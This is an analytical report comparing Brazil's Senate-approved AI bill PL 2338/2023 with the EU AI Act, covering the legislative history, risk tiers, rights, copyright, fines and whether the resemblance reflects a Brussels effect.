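# Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) and the influence of the EU AI Act

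## The bill, the EU AI Act and the meaning of "Brussels effect"

Brazil's PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, "bill") would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to the risk of each use. The Senate, the upper house of Congress, approved it on 10 December 2024, and it has been before the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since March 2025. The bill resembles the AI Act, a regulation that the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024. Both texts prohibit a short list of uses, permit a longer list on strict conditions and put much lighter duties on the rest. Commentators therefore often present the bill as a case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is unclear whether this is evidence that the EU sets the world's AI rules, because the bill is not yet law and two laws can look alike for several reasons.

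Well-informed descriptions of the bill differ on how closely it follows the EU AI Act. On the eve of the Senate vote, the law firm Covington told clients the bill was "modeled on the EU AI Act". *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, lists the AI Act as one of several international models for the bill and notes the bill's emphasis on Brazil's technological sovereignty. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) acknowledged that the version then before the Senate mirrored the AI Act in many aspects, including a similar list of high-risk uses, but they rejected the label "Brussels effect", mainly because the Brazilian text also gives individuals enforceable rights.

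None of these is conclusive. Covington's phrase is one line in a client alert and doesn't explain how the modelling happened. Laura Schertel Mendes sat on the commission that drafted the bill, so she knew the drafting first-hand but also had a reason to defend the bill's originality. The commentators cited here all accept that the texts overlap, but they disagree about where the overlap came from and what to call it.

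### What the AI Act does

The AI Act regulates uses of AI in tiers, according to risk. It prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal under heavy conditions. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so that people can know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses face few or no new duties. For high-risk systems, the main burden falls on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. A provider has to manage risks over the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system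 performs. The Act also covers importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, fall under separate rules because they have no single use to place in a tier. Their providers must document the models and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for such models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, foresaw that amendments might add some, and EU legislators did so. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages.

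The EU has postponed the AI Act's most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendments kept the Act's risk tiers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's proposal for these amendments, found that it left the risk categories alone, and DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final version as neither a suspension of the AI Act nor a wholesale deregulation. The amendments also added new prohibited practices. As of December 2026, no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so foreign legislators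 who copy them have no record of how they work in practice.

### Strict and loose senses of the Brussels effect

The term "Brussels effect" comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) aims to explain how EU rules on matters such as competition, privacy and health take hold in other countries even when the EU has not negotiated a treaty.

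Few global firms can afford to give up the EU market, and EU rules are often the strictest they face. A firm that stays must build at least one product that complies, which it can sell everywhere or only in the EU, with a laxer version for other markets. If separate versions are impractical or cost too much, the firm applies EU rules worldwide, even though laws outside the EU don't require it. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions for it. The regulator needs a large domestic market, the capacity to regulate and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must govern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, which is usually true of consumers but not of capital. Firms must also gain more from a single global standard than from the freedom to use laxer ones where the law allows.

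The de jure Brussels effect, in the strict sense of the 2014 article, develops from this. An exporter that already bears the cost of following EU rules competes in its home market with firms that sell only there and don't bear that cost. It can remove this disadvantage by lobbying its own government to apply the same rules to everyone. If the lobbying works, the EU standard becomes law in that country. For the term to apply in this sense, companies must adjust before legislators do. Bradford did not regard this as the normal outcome. She wrote that other states often do not formally adopt EU rules, and she named American competition law, privacy law and food safety as fields in which much of global business followed EU rules while the United States kept its own.

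The 2014 article also distinguishes the whole process from a country willingly adopting another's law. On that account, the theory does not cover emulation, where a parliament adopts EU rules because it sees them as a good model.

The bill falls well within the looser sense of "Brussels effect", which Bradford herself has used. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) defines the de jure effect as "the adoption of EU-style regulations by foreign governments". In this account, companies that already comply may lobby for such rules, but governments also draw on the EU's regulatory experience and technical assistance. EU rules are detailed, as is usual in the civil law tradition, and available in many languages, which makes them easier for a country with a less experienced administration to copy. Bradford describes this as a way for such a country to outsource part of its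 regulatory work to Brussels.

Siegmann and Anderljung went looser still. They counted any foreign rule that EU regulation has influenced, allowed for degrees of influence, and separated four channels through which it might travel:

- **Blueprint.** A foreign government adopts EU rules voluntarily because it expects them to serve its own goals.
- **Multilateral.** The EU promotes its rules in negotiations and in international bodies, such as those that write technical standards.
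- **De facto.** Multinationals that already comply lobby for equal rules. This is Bradford's strict sense.
- **Conditionality.** The EU uses trade requirements or economic pressure to encourage adoption.

For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung found conditionality implausible at the time and the blueprint channel plausible, above all in jurisdictions smaller than the United States and China that need compatibility with the EU and have no large AI companies of their own to resist such rules. Brazil broadly fits that description. Past cases also support the blueprint channel more than the lobbying channel. The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products served as a template in more than a dozen countries, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung found the lobbying channel demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. That count dates from 2022, and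 influence by lobbying is hard to observe, so the true number may be higher. Even so, the strict effect is rare, and anyone who claims it for a new law should provide evidence of the lobbying.

Critics of the EU tend to use the loose sense too. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the adoption of EU-style digital rules in poorer countries as "regulatory imperialism". Bradford had disputed that charge in 2014, arguing that the EU's influence abroad was largely a by-product of building its own single market. Her argument concerns the EU's intentions, so it only partly addresses ITIF's objection, which is about the costs to the countries that adopt the rules.

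The interpretation of the Brazilian case depends heavily on the definition used. Under the strict definition, a close match between the two texts proves little. There would also need to be evidence that companies preparing for the AI Act, or already subject to it, pressed Brazil's Congress for equivalent rules. Under the loose definition, the match counts for much more, but it is still not enough, because even the loosest definition requires that the European text influenced the Brazilian one. Siegmann and Anderljung caution that it is hard to tell a country that follows the EU from one that is responding to the same regulatory need. Bradford's 2021 wording also refers to adoption, and a bill that has passed only one of two chambers can show influence on drafting, which is weaker than adoption.

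Within their blueprint channel, a country may imitate EU rules before anyone knows the results, because it trusts the EU's competence, or it may learn from the results once they are known. None of the AI Act's prohibitions or duties applied yet when Brazil's senators voted in December 2024, so if the senators followed the EU, they were imitating it.

### The bill's path to the Chamber

In 2021 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed PL 21/2020, a shorter bill that was not risk-based and mostly set out principles for the use of AI, and sent it to the Senate. In 2022 the Senate, by an act of its president, created a commission of jurists to write a substitute for the pending bills (Senado Federal, *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). The jurists began work in February 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a European Commission proposal less than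 a year old, and consulted experts and civil society groups.

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, fifteen months before the AI Act entered into force. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill, tracks its progress from that point almost day by day.

On 16 August 2023 the Senate's presidency joined the bill to five others on AI, including PL 21/2020, and sent them to a temporary committee on the subject. A week later Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and the revised text on which a committee votes. The committee held ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, beginning with one on the jurists' report, and four more in July and September 2024. The speakers included company representatives, regulators, academics,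 trade unionists and musicians. An official of the European Commission also spoke on 31 October 2023, in a session on crime and criminal justice. His appearance shows that the committee had direct contact with the EU institutions, but one speaker among dozens is little evidence of who shaped the text.

Gomes delivered his first report on 7 June 2024 and kept revising it until the day of the committee's vote. According to Covington, the committee needed five deadline extensions, and the resulting text incorporated 85 amendments, some only in part. The committee approved it by symbolic vote on 5 December 2024, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024).

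The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, again by a symbolic vote, in which the chamber decides without a formal count and senators who object say so for the record. The official record lists four opponents: Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão and Magno Malta. The news site Congresso em Foco left out Malta, but the official record is the better authority. Accounts that call the vote unanimous or date it to 2025 are wrong. Without a roll call, there is no record of how many of the 81 senators actively supported the bill, so the vote is poor evidence of how broad the agreement was.

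The senators approved a complete replacement for the text that Pacheco had introduced, so anyone comparing the bill with the AI Act has to specify whether they mean the version of May 2023 or the Senate text of December 2024. As a result of the approval, seven competing bills were archived, including PL 21/2020. On 17 March 2025 the Senate sent its text to the Chamber, which has to review it under article 65 of the Constitution.

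Under Article 65, the Chamber can reject the bill, pass it unchanged or amend it. Rejection ends the process, while a bill passed unchanged goes straight to the president of the Republic. If the Chamber amends the bill, the amended parts return to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the changes but cannot rewrite the bill. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, in whole or in part. Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

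Covington expected further amendments even before the Senate voted, and the Chamber has since been working on its own text. Lins (2026) reported in June, in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate before moving ahead. That caution fits the procedure, since the Senate would have the final say on any changes the Chamber makes. By mid-July the Chamber had postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

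## What the bill takes from the AI Act and what it changes

The Senate text takes its risk tiers, most of its prohibited and high-risk uses and, in a few places, its wording from the AI Act. It differs from the Act mainly on individual rights, enforcement, copyright and liability. The Senate text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024) has 80 articles, compared with 113 articles and 13 annexes in the AI Act.

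### Prohibited uses

Article 13 of the Senate text lists the prohibited uses, which the bill calls excessive risk. Five of them have a counterpart in Article 5 of the AI Act:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm them or others
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end
- predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour
- social scoring
- live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions

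The Senate text bans autonomous weapons and systems for producing child sexual abuse material, neither of which the AI Act banned when it was adopted in 2024. It omits three EU bans: on scraping facial images to build recognition databases, on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and on reading emotions at work or in schools. It treats emotion recognition as high-risk instead.

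The AI Act and the Brazilian bill both ban social scoring, but the bill's ban applies only to public authorities, while the Act's also covers companies. A private platform that rated people's behaviour and used the score to shut them out of unrelated services could break the EU rule but not the Brazilian one. The ban in the European Commission's 2021 proposal also applied only to public authorities, but EU legislators later removed that limit.

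The Brazilian bill allows more exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition than the AI Act does. The AI Act lets police use it to search for certain victims and missing persons, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Senate text also allows it for catching offenders in the act when the crime carries more than two years, for recapturing fugitives and for carrying out arrest warrants of any kind. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), published by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital rights groups, objects that these exceptions would legalise much of the facial recognition that Brazilian police already use. The objection is fair for the warrant exception, which lets police scan a crowd for anyone a court has ordered arrested. The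 Brazilian ban is stricter in one respect, because the EU ban applies only to law enforcement, while Article 13 of the bill has no such limit and none of its exceptions fits a shop or a stadium acting for its own purposes.

The coalition also criticises the words "for the purpose of", which introduce the bans on manipulation, crime prediction and abuse material. A tool that can generate abuse material might escape the ban if its maker built it for another purpose. The bill's Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, by contrast, covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

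The weapons ban would mainly apply to police forces, private security and systems with both military and civilian uses, because Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses altogether. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a civil society submission to the Chamber, asked for the Brazilian exemption to be conditional on due process and the law's principles.

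### High-risk uses

Article 14 of the Senate text names twelve high-risk uses. Most are also in Annex III of the AI Act: critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, emergency calls, criminal investigation, the courts, emotion recognition and border control. Brazil also lists autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU regulates mainly through its product safety laws. Only the EU list names life and health insurance pricing and systems meant to influence elections.

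Parts of the Brazilian list nearly copy EU text. One item covers police searches of large datasets, from different sources or in different formats, to find behavioural patterns. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained nearly the same item, but the EU dropped it before adopting the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede reproduces in Portuguese, also use *pessoa singular* for a human being in three places. That is the usual legal term in Portugal and in the EU's Portuguese-language legislation. Brazilian statutes normally use *pessoa natural*, as the Senate text does elsewhere. These passages were almost certainly copied from an EU text in Portuguese.

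Copying from the AI Act left at least one inconsistency in the bill. The AI Act bans predicting crime *solely* from profiling or personality traits and treats other crime prediction by police as high-risk. Article 13 of the Senate text omits "solely" and appears to ban all crime prediction based on profiling or personality traits, but Article 14 lists predicting offences from profiles as a permitted high-risk use for administrative authorities.

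The AI Act and the May 2023 version of the bill both classify credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate text does not name it. Idec (2024), a consumer group, had already called this omission a gap in the May 2024 draft, before the vote. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to put credit scoring back, arguing that discriminatory scores can cut people off from credit. It could still count as high-risk if regulators decide that credit is an "essential" private service, which Article 14 covers, or if they add credit scoring to the list under Article 15.

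The bill's whole high-risk tier depends on regulators. Article 16 tells the sectoral authorities to draw up the precise lists of high-risk systems within the purposes set by Article 14. The EU's list, Annex III, applies directly, although the Commission can amend it. Both laws exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision, but only the EU withholds this exemption from systems that profile people.

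### Rights, assessments and regulators

Article 5 of the Senate text gives every person or group affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, the right to know that they are interacting with one, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. For high-risk uses, Article 6 adds the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review. People can enforce these rights before the regulator or in court, individually or collectively.

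*Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, points out that the AI Act has no comparable chapter on rights. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) and a right to complain to a regulator (Article 85). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds rights to human intervention in decisions made solely by machine and to contest them. Brazil and the EU therefore differ less on rights than the bill and the AI Act do, which somewhat weakens Mendes and Kira's rights-based argument. Their argument still applies where a person makes the final decision with a machine's help, because the Brazilian right to human intervention would cover such decisions and the GDPR's generally doesn't.

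The Brazilian rights also have exceptions. Trade secrets limit what companies must explain, and Article 8 of the bill waives human supervision where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, if the company adopts an effective alternative. The AI Act has no such general waiver for high-risk systems.

The bill and the AI Act also differ in what a company must do before it releases a high-risk system. In the EU, the provider must complete a check called a conformity assessment, then sign a declaration and affix the CE mark. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. In Brazil, Article 12 makes an initial self-assessment of the risk level optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI, though a regulator can ask for one. High-risk systems then need an algorithmic impact assessment, which weighs risks and benefits to fundamental rights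 and sets out how to reduce the harms. The company must share the assessment with the regulator and publish its conclusions. The EU requires a comparable rights assessment only from some deployers, chiefly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

Enforcement would fall to the SIA, a system of regulators (Articles 45 to 49). The ANPD, the data protection authority, would coordinate them and set general rules. Existing regulators, such as Anvisa for health and the Central Bank for finance, would write and enforce the rules for their sectors. In a legal opinion, Palma (2025) describes the ANPD as the "residual" regulator, meaning that it would cover activities that have no other regulator. The EU system is less centralised than *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024)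 suggests when it contrasts the SIA with a European model built around the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, and financial supervisors generally do so for banks. The larger difference is that Brazil would leave more rule-making to sectoral regulators.

Like the AI Act, the bill would let companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision, in a regulatory sandbox, while keeping them liable for damage to others. Its bans would apply 180 days after publication and most other duties after 730 days, close to the six and 24 months in the AI Act's original timetable.

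### General-purpose AI and synthetic content

Article 29 of the Senate text requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to assess the risks of their systems, including systemic risk. The bill defines systemic risk as possible adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. If developers find systemic risk, Article 30 requires them, before commercial release, to describe the model, document tests and remaining risks, use lawfully obtained data, publish a summary of the training data, reduce energy use and write usable instructions. An open-source licence does not exempt them.

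Several of these duties resemble the AI Act's, but the two texts apply them under different conditions. The EU applies its basic duties to general-purpose models, although it exempts open-source ones from some of the documentation. It requires adversarial testing, serious-incident reporting, cybersecurity and similar measures only for models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The EU's definition of systemic risk, too, includes effects on fundamental rights, but it covers only the most capable models.

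Unlike the AI Act, the Brazilian bill sets no computing threshold for systemic risk. A small image generator widely used to make fake nude pictures could pose a systemic risk under the Brazilian definition, but would probably fall outside the EU category because it needs little computing power. The drawback is that the developer first judges whether a model poses a systemic risk, without a clear threshold to apply.

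The bill matches the AI Act more closely on synthetic content. Article 19 of the bill requires systems that generate images, audio, video or text to include an identifier that lets others check the content's origin or authenticity. Article 50 of the AI Act requires machine-readable marking for the same purpose. Both relax the rules on how artistic works must disclose such content.

### Copyright and liability

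The copyright chapter goes well beyond the AI Act. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected content they used. Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works, and Article 65 requires companies that use protected content to pay for it, through collective or direct negotiation. The payment must reflect factors such as the size of the company and the effect on competition with the original works. Research bodies, museums, archives and libraries may mine lawfully accessed works without permission for non-commercial purposes, unless they have ties to a for-profit AI provider.

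Besides the training summary, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. It does not require them to pay rights holders. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. Current Brazilian law is stricter. According to Ministry of Culture slides published by the Chamber of Deputies, it generally requires the rights holder's prior and express authorisation.

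Foreign authors who live outside Brazil would receive payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Since EU law has no equivalent right to payment, many European authors might not qualify.

The bill mostly leaves liability to existing law. The Consumer Defence Code, which generally doesn't require victims to prove fault, would govern harm to consumers, and the Civil Code would govern other cases. Article 36 makes the system's risk only one criterion for deciding whether a victim must prove fault, alongside the system's autonomy and the nature of the parties, though FIEMG describes the risk class as decisive. The main help for victims is in Article 37, which requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is at a disadvantage or when the system's workings make proof too onerous. The AI Act has no rules on compensation, which the EU handles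 in a separate product liability directive, revised in 2024 to cover software.

### Counting the obligations

*Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a preliminary study by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, counted 68 obligations in the bill and 43 in the AI Act. Half of the bill's obligations (34) apply to developers, distributors and deployers alike, while 41 of the AI Act's 43 apply to providers and 14 to distributors. The study also found 14 obligations specific to the public sector in the bill and none set out that way in the AI Act.

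The totals depend heavily on what counts as one obligation. The Brazilian list has five entries on copyright, four of which divide up a single duty to pay. It also includes the optional self-assessment in Article 12 and counts individual rights, such as the right to privacy, as obligations. Removing the public-sector entries, the copyright entries and the optional assessment lowers the total from 68 to 48, close to the European figure. The EU list might need similar cuts, but the study itemises only the Brazilian side, so 48 is not a corrected count. The AI Act also contains some duties for public bodies, such as registering their use of high-risk systems.

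The figures on who bears the duties are more informative, but they also need adjusting because all 14 public-sector entries are among the 34 obligations shared by all three actors. Without those entries, the shared proportion falls from half to 37% (20 of 54), which still suggests a difference from the AI Act's focus on providers. None of these numbers measures how much work the duties require. One EU conformity assessment could take more work than several Brazilian transparency duties, and the bill's Article 18 limits each actor's duties to its own stage of the system's life.

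### A CV-screening tool under both laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses it to choose whom to interview. Both the bill and the AI Act treat the tool as high-risk. Under the bill, the retailer might argue against that classification by saying the ranking did not influence the decision. That argument would fail in the EU, because ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling, and the AI Act always treats hiring tools that profile people as high-risk.

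| Step | Senate text | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Algorithmic impact assessment, shared with the regulator, with public conclusions (Arts. 25–28) | Provider's own conformity assessment, declaration, CE mark and registration (Arts. 43, 47–49) |
| Software company | Record governance measures and system operation, test security, make results interpretable, reduce bias (Art. 18) | Manage risk and data quality, document the system, keep logs, enable human oversight, ensure accuracy and cybersecurity (Arts. 9–15) |
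| Retailer | Document use, tests and the degree of human supervision; check for discriminatory results (Art. 18) | Follow instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the tool and keep logs (Art. 26) |
| Applicant | Notice, explanation, contestation and human review (Arts. 5–6) | Notice, explanation and complaint (Arts. 26, 85–86) |
| Serious incident | Report to the regulator (Art. 42) | Report to the national authority (Art. 73) |
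| Regulator | Probably the ANPD, unless the government names a sectoral authority for hiring | National market surveillance authority |

The software company would do more of the compliance work in the EU, where it must meet detailed product requirements before sale. In Brazil, the retailer would do more of it and might also have to help with the impact assessment. The wording of Article 25 of the bill is unclear on this last point. It puts the duty on developers and deployers who place a system on the market, so a retailer that only uses the tool may not be covered.

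An applicant whom a hiring tool ranked low would have a stronger legal position in Brazil than in the EU. In Brazil she could demand an explanation and a human review even if a recruiter had approved the shortlist. In the EU she could ask for an explanation and complain to the regulator, but she would generally have a right to human intervention only if the tool had in effect made the decision alone. If she sued in Brazil, the judge could also require the defendant to prove that the tool had not caused unlawful harm.

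### The maximum fine for a firm with R$10 billion in turnover

Article 50 of the Senate text limits a fine "in total" to R$50 million per violation and, for private companies, to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The R$50 million limit appears to apply even when 2% of revenue is higher, because the article later refers to "the total limit", in the singular, and Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, uses the same two numbers with R$50 million as the ceiling. On this reading, the maximum fine per violation for a firm with R$10 billion in such revenue would be R$50 million, or 0.5% of that revenue, rather than R$200 million. The 2% limit would matter only for firms with revenue below R$2.5 billion.

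Under the AI Act, by contrast, the maximum fine for a large company that engages in a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is *higher*. If the R$10 billion were the firm's worldwide turnover, 7% would be R$700 million, fourteen times the Brazilian maximum. The €35 million limit would not apply because it is lower, about R$210 million at six reais to the euro. For breaches of the high-risk rules, the EU rate is 3%, or R$300 million.

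The difference grows for multinationals, because Brazil counts only revenue earned in Brazil. A group with revenue of R$10 billion in Brazil and R$100 billion worldwide would face a fine of up to R$7 billion under the EU's top tier, but at most R$50 million per violation in Brazil. For prohibited systems, though, Article 50 of the bill also requires regulators to suspend the company's activities, in part or in full, which could cost a large company far more than the fine.

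## Whether the European law caused the Brazilian one

The near-verbatim passages in the Senate text show that its drafters used an EU text, but not why they used it or whether Brazil would have written something similar anyway. Commentators explain the resemblance as emulation, selective adaptation or convergence.

*The "Brussels Effect" in the Brazilian regulation of the digital environment* (2025), a thesis at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, supports the view that Brazil emulated the EU. It describes Brazil as one of the first countries to replicate EU rules on data protection, online platforms and AI.

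Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities*, compared plans for AI regulators in Brazil and Chile and found "selective adaptation", in which legislators start from a European framework and reshape it to fit local institutions and budgets. In a University of Brasília dissertation on AI policy from 2017 to 2024, Hungria similarly concluded that Brazil wants to combine global ethical principles with support for local technology.

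Brazil and the EU may have converged because both drew on the same international ideas. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), in *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, argue that risk-based regulation became prominent with the EU's proposal but also appears in texts from the OECD, UNESCO, Canada and the United States. Bruno Bioni led the jurists' working group on risk categories, and his co-authors assisted it with research. They knew the drafting well but, like Mendes, had a stake in how others saw it.

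### What the jurists drew on

Brazilian legislators introduced two AI bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 21/2020, before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, so the Act did not give Brazil the idea of an AI law. According to a Senado Federal transcript, a speaker at one of the jurists' meetings said the Chamber's earlier bill had already settled whether Brazil should regulate AI. Saverino and colleagues write that the AI Act's Brussels effect began in Brazil "even before it was approved". This could be true of the jurists' draft, but not of the first two bills.

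The jurists worked from earlier European texts, not the final Act, which the EU adopted about 18 months after they delivered their draft on 6 December 2022. The draft, printed in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), mostly calls a regulatory sandbox a *sandbox regulatório*, but Article 41, which keeps participants liable for harm to others, uses *ambiente de testagem da regulamentação da inteligência artificial*. The Portuguese version of the Commission's proposal uses the same term, and the rest of the sentence in Article 41 is almost identical to one in the proposal's Article 53.

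The jurists' definition of AI seems to come from a later European draft than the Commission's. They defined an AI system as one that infers how to reach a set of objectives through machine learning and/or logic and knowledge representation. The Commission had put its list of techniques in an annex. The jurists' wording is closer to the text that EU governments negotiated in the Council during 2022 and adopted on the day the jurists delivered their own.

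The jurists also changed what they borrowed. Mendes, their commission's rapporteur, said when presenting the draft on 1 December 2022 that some documents used "user" for the organisation that operates a system. The jurists chose "operator" because Brazilians take "user" to mean the end consumer, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). "User" was the European Commission's term at the time.

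Other parts of the draft have other sources. Its first principle, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", is also the first of the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The law firm note *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) reported that the jurists relied on OECD recommendations, as PL 21/2020 had. The definitions of direct and indirect discrimination come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional rank in Brazil. The limits on fines match the LGPD's. Mendes told the commission that the bans on manipulation paralleled existing prohibitions in the Consumer Defence Code, so they were perhaps not very new.

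In their report, the jurists denied that the draft was a "legal transplant" and said that Brazil's circumstances required its own rules. They had held hearings with more than 50 speakers and received 102 written submissions. Senate staff also gave them a study of AI regulators in 31 countries, 18 of them EU members. Two European Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Eike Graf, spoke at the jurists' international seminar in June 2022, as did an official of the US Federal Trade Commission and speakers from African and Latin American organisations.

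On this record, convergence is a good explanation of the principles and several definitions but a poor one of the risk tiers. The OECD principles, the LGPD and the Consumer Defence Code contain no lists of banned and high-risk AI uses, and the Canadian bill of June 2022 left its categories to later regulations. Mendes was right that the proposals then under discussion commonly graded AI by risk, but the specific items in the Brazilian lists point to the Commission's proposal as their source.

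The jurists departed from that proposal most clearly in their chapter on rights. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the AI Act protects rights only to a limited extent because it is written as product safety law, and that countries using it as a template will import this weakness. The EU wrote it that way because it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the single market. Brazil's Congress is under no such constraint. The article doesn't examine the Brazilian bill, but the jurists' decision to add enforceable rights fits its argument and is hard to explain as simple copying.

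### Whether later drafts followed Brussels

If the senators were following the EU, their changes to the May 2023 bill should match the changes EU legislators made to the Commission's proposal. The table compares the four texts, using the English translation of the May 2023 bill in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023).

| Matter | EU proposal, 2021 | Bill, May 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Senate text, December 2024 |
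|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software made with listed techniques | Names machine learning and logic-based approaches | Names no techniques | Close to the AI Act's wording |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | One clause, on the initial risk assessment | Separate rules | Separate rules |
| Systemic risk | No specific rules | A general principle | Extra duties for the most capable models | Extra duties where developers find such risk |
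| Ban on social scoring | Public authorities | Public authorities | Public authorities and companies | Public authorities |
| Police searches of large datasets | High-risk | High-risk | Not listed | High-risk |

The bill's definition of AI changed in the same direction as the EU's, but both legislatures were moving towards the OECD's definition. Almada and Radu note that the EU dropped its list of techniques to match international definitions, notably the OECD's. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, put very similar wording into his draft of June 2024. He could have taken it from the OECD or from the AI Act, so this change does not favour either explanation.

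The rules on general-purpose AI are better evidence of EU influence. In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) wrote that he had added them to bring the bill closer to the "international context". He did not name the EU, though its negotiators had agreed their own rules on such models six months earlier. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had given both legislatures a reason to act, so the timing alone is weak evidence of that influence.

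The bill's use of systemic risk is harder to explain without the AI Act. According to DataGuidance's *Brazil*, a dated log of the bill's progress, the committee added duties based on systemic risk on 28 November 2024, almost four months after the Act entered into force. The Senate probably took the idea from the Act, although it defined the term more broadly.

The last two rows of the table are evidence against close imitation. The senators had the final AI Act for four months before they voted, yet they kept the narrower ban on social scoring and the police clause that the EU had deleted. They updated the disputed or newly topical parts of the bill and left much of the rest as the jurists had written it in 2022.

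### What domestic bargaining changed

The May 2023 bill let the government choose a single competent authority. According to Saverino and colleagues, the ANPD objected that a separate AI regulator would overlap with its own work. In June 2024 Gomes replaced the single authority with the SIA, which he presented as a way to strengthen the sectoral regulators and coordinate them with the central one. Later changes made the ANPD the coordinator.

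The AI Act offered no single model for a regulator because, as Saverino and colleagues point out, it lets EU countries create a new agency, use an existing one or combine the two. Their comparison with Chile also shows that a bill can name the EU as a source without following it. The preamble of a Chilean bill of April 2023 cites the AI Act as its basis, yet the bill required prior authorisation for every AI system, which the Act does not. Chile's later government bill, like Brazil's, gives a central role to the data protection agency. But their study compares legal texts, and its account of Brazil uses a draft older than the Senate text, so it can't show which negotiations produced the final arrangement.

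Gomes added a section on workers in June 2024 and removed most of it on 28 November. The deleted rules included measures to limit mass dismissals and guarantee human review of automated decisions about workers. In an opinion article for the left-wing news site Brasil de Fato, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that the CNI, Brazil's national industry confederation, had pressed for the removal of these protections. Both wanted a stronger bill. The order of events supports their account but doesn't prove that the CNI's request was decisive.

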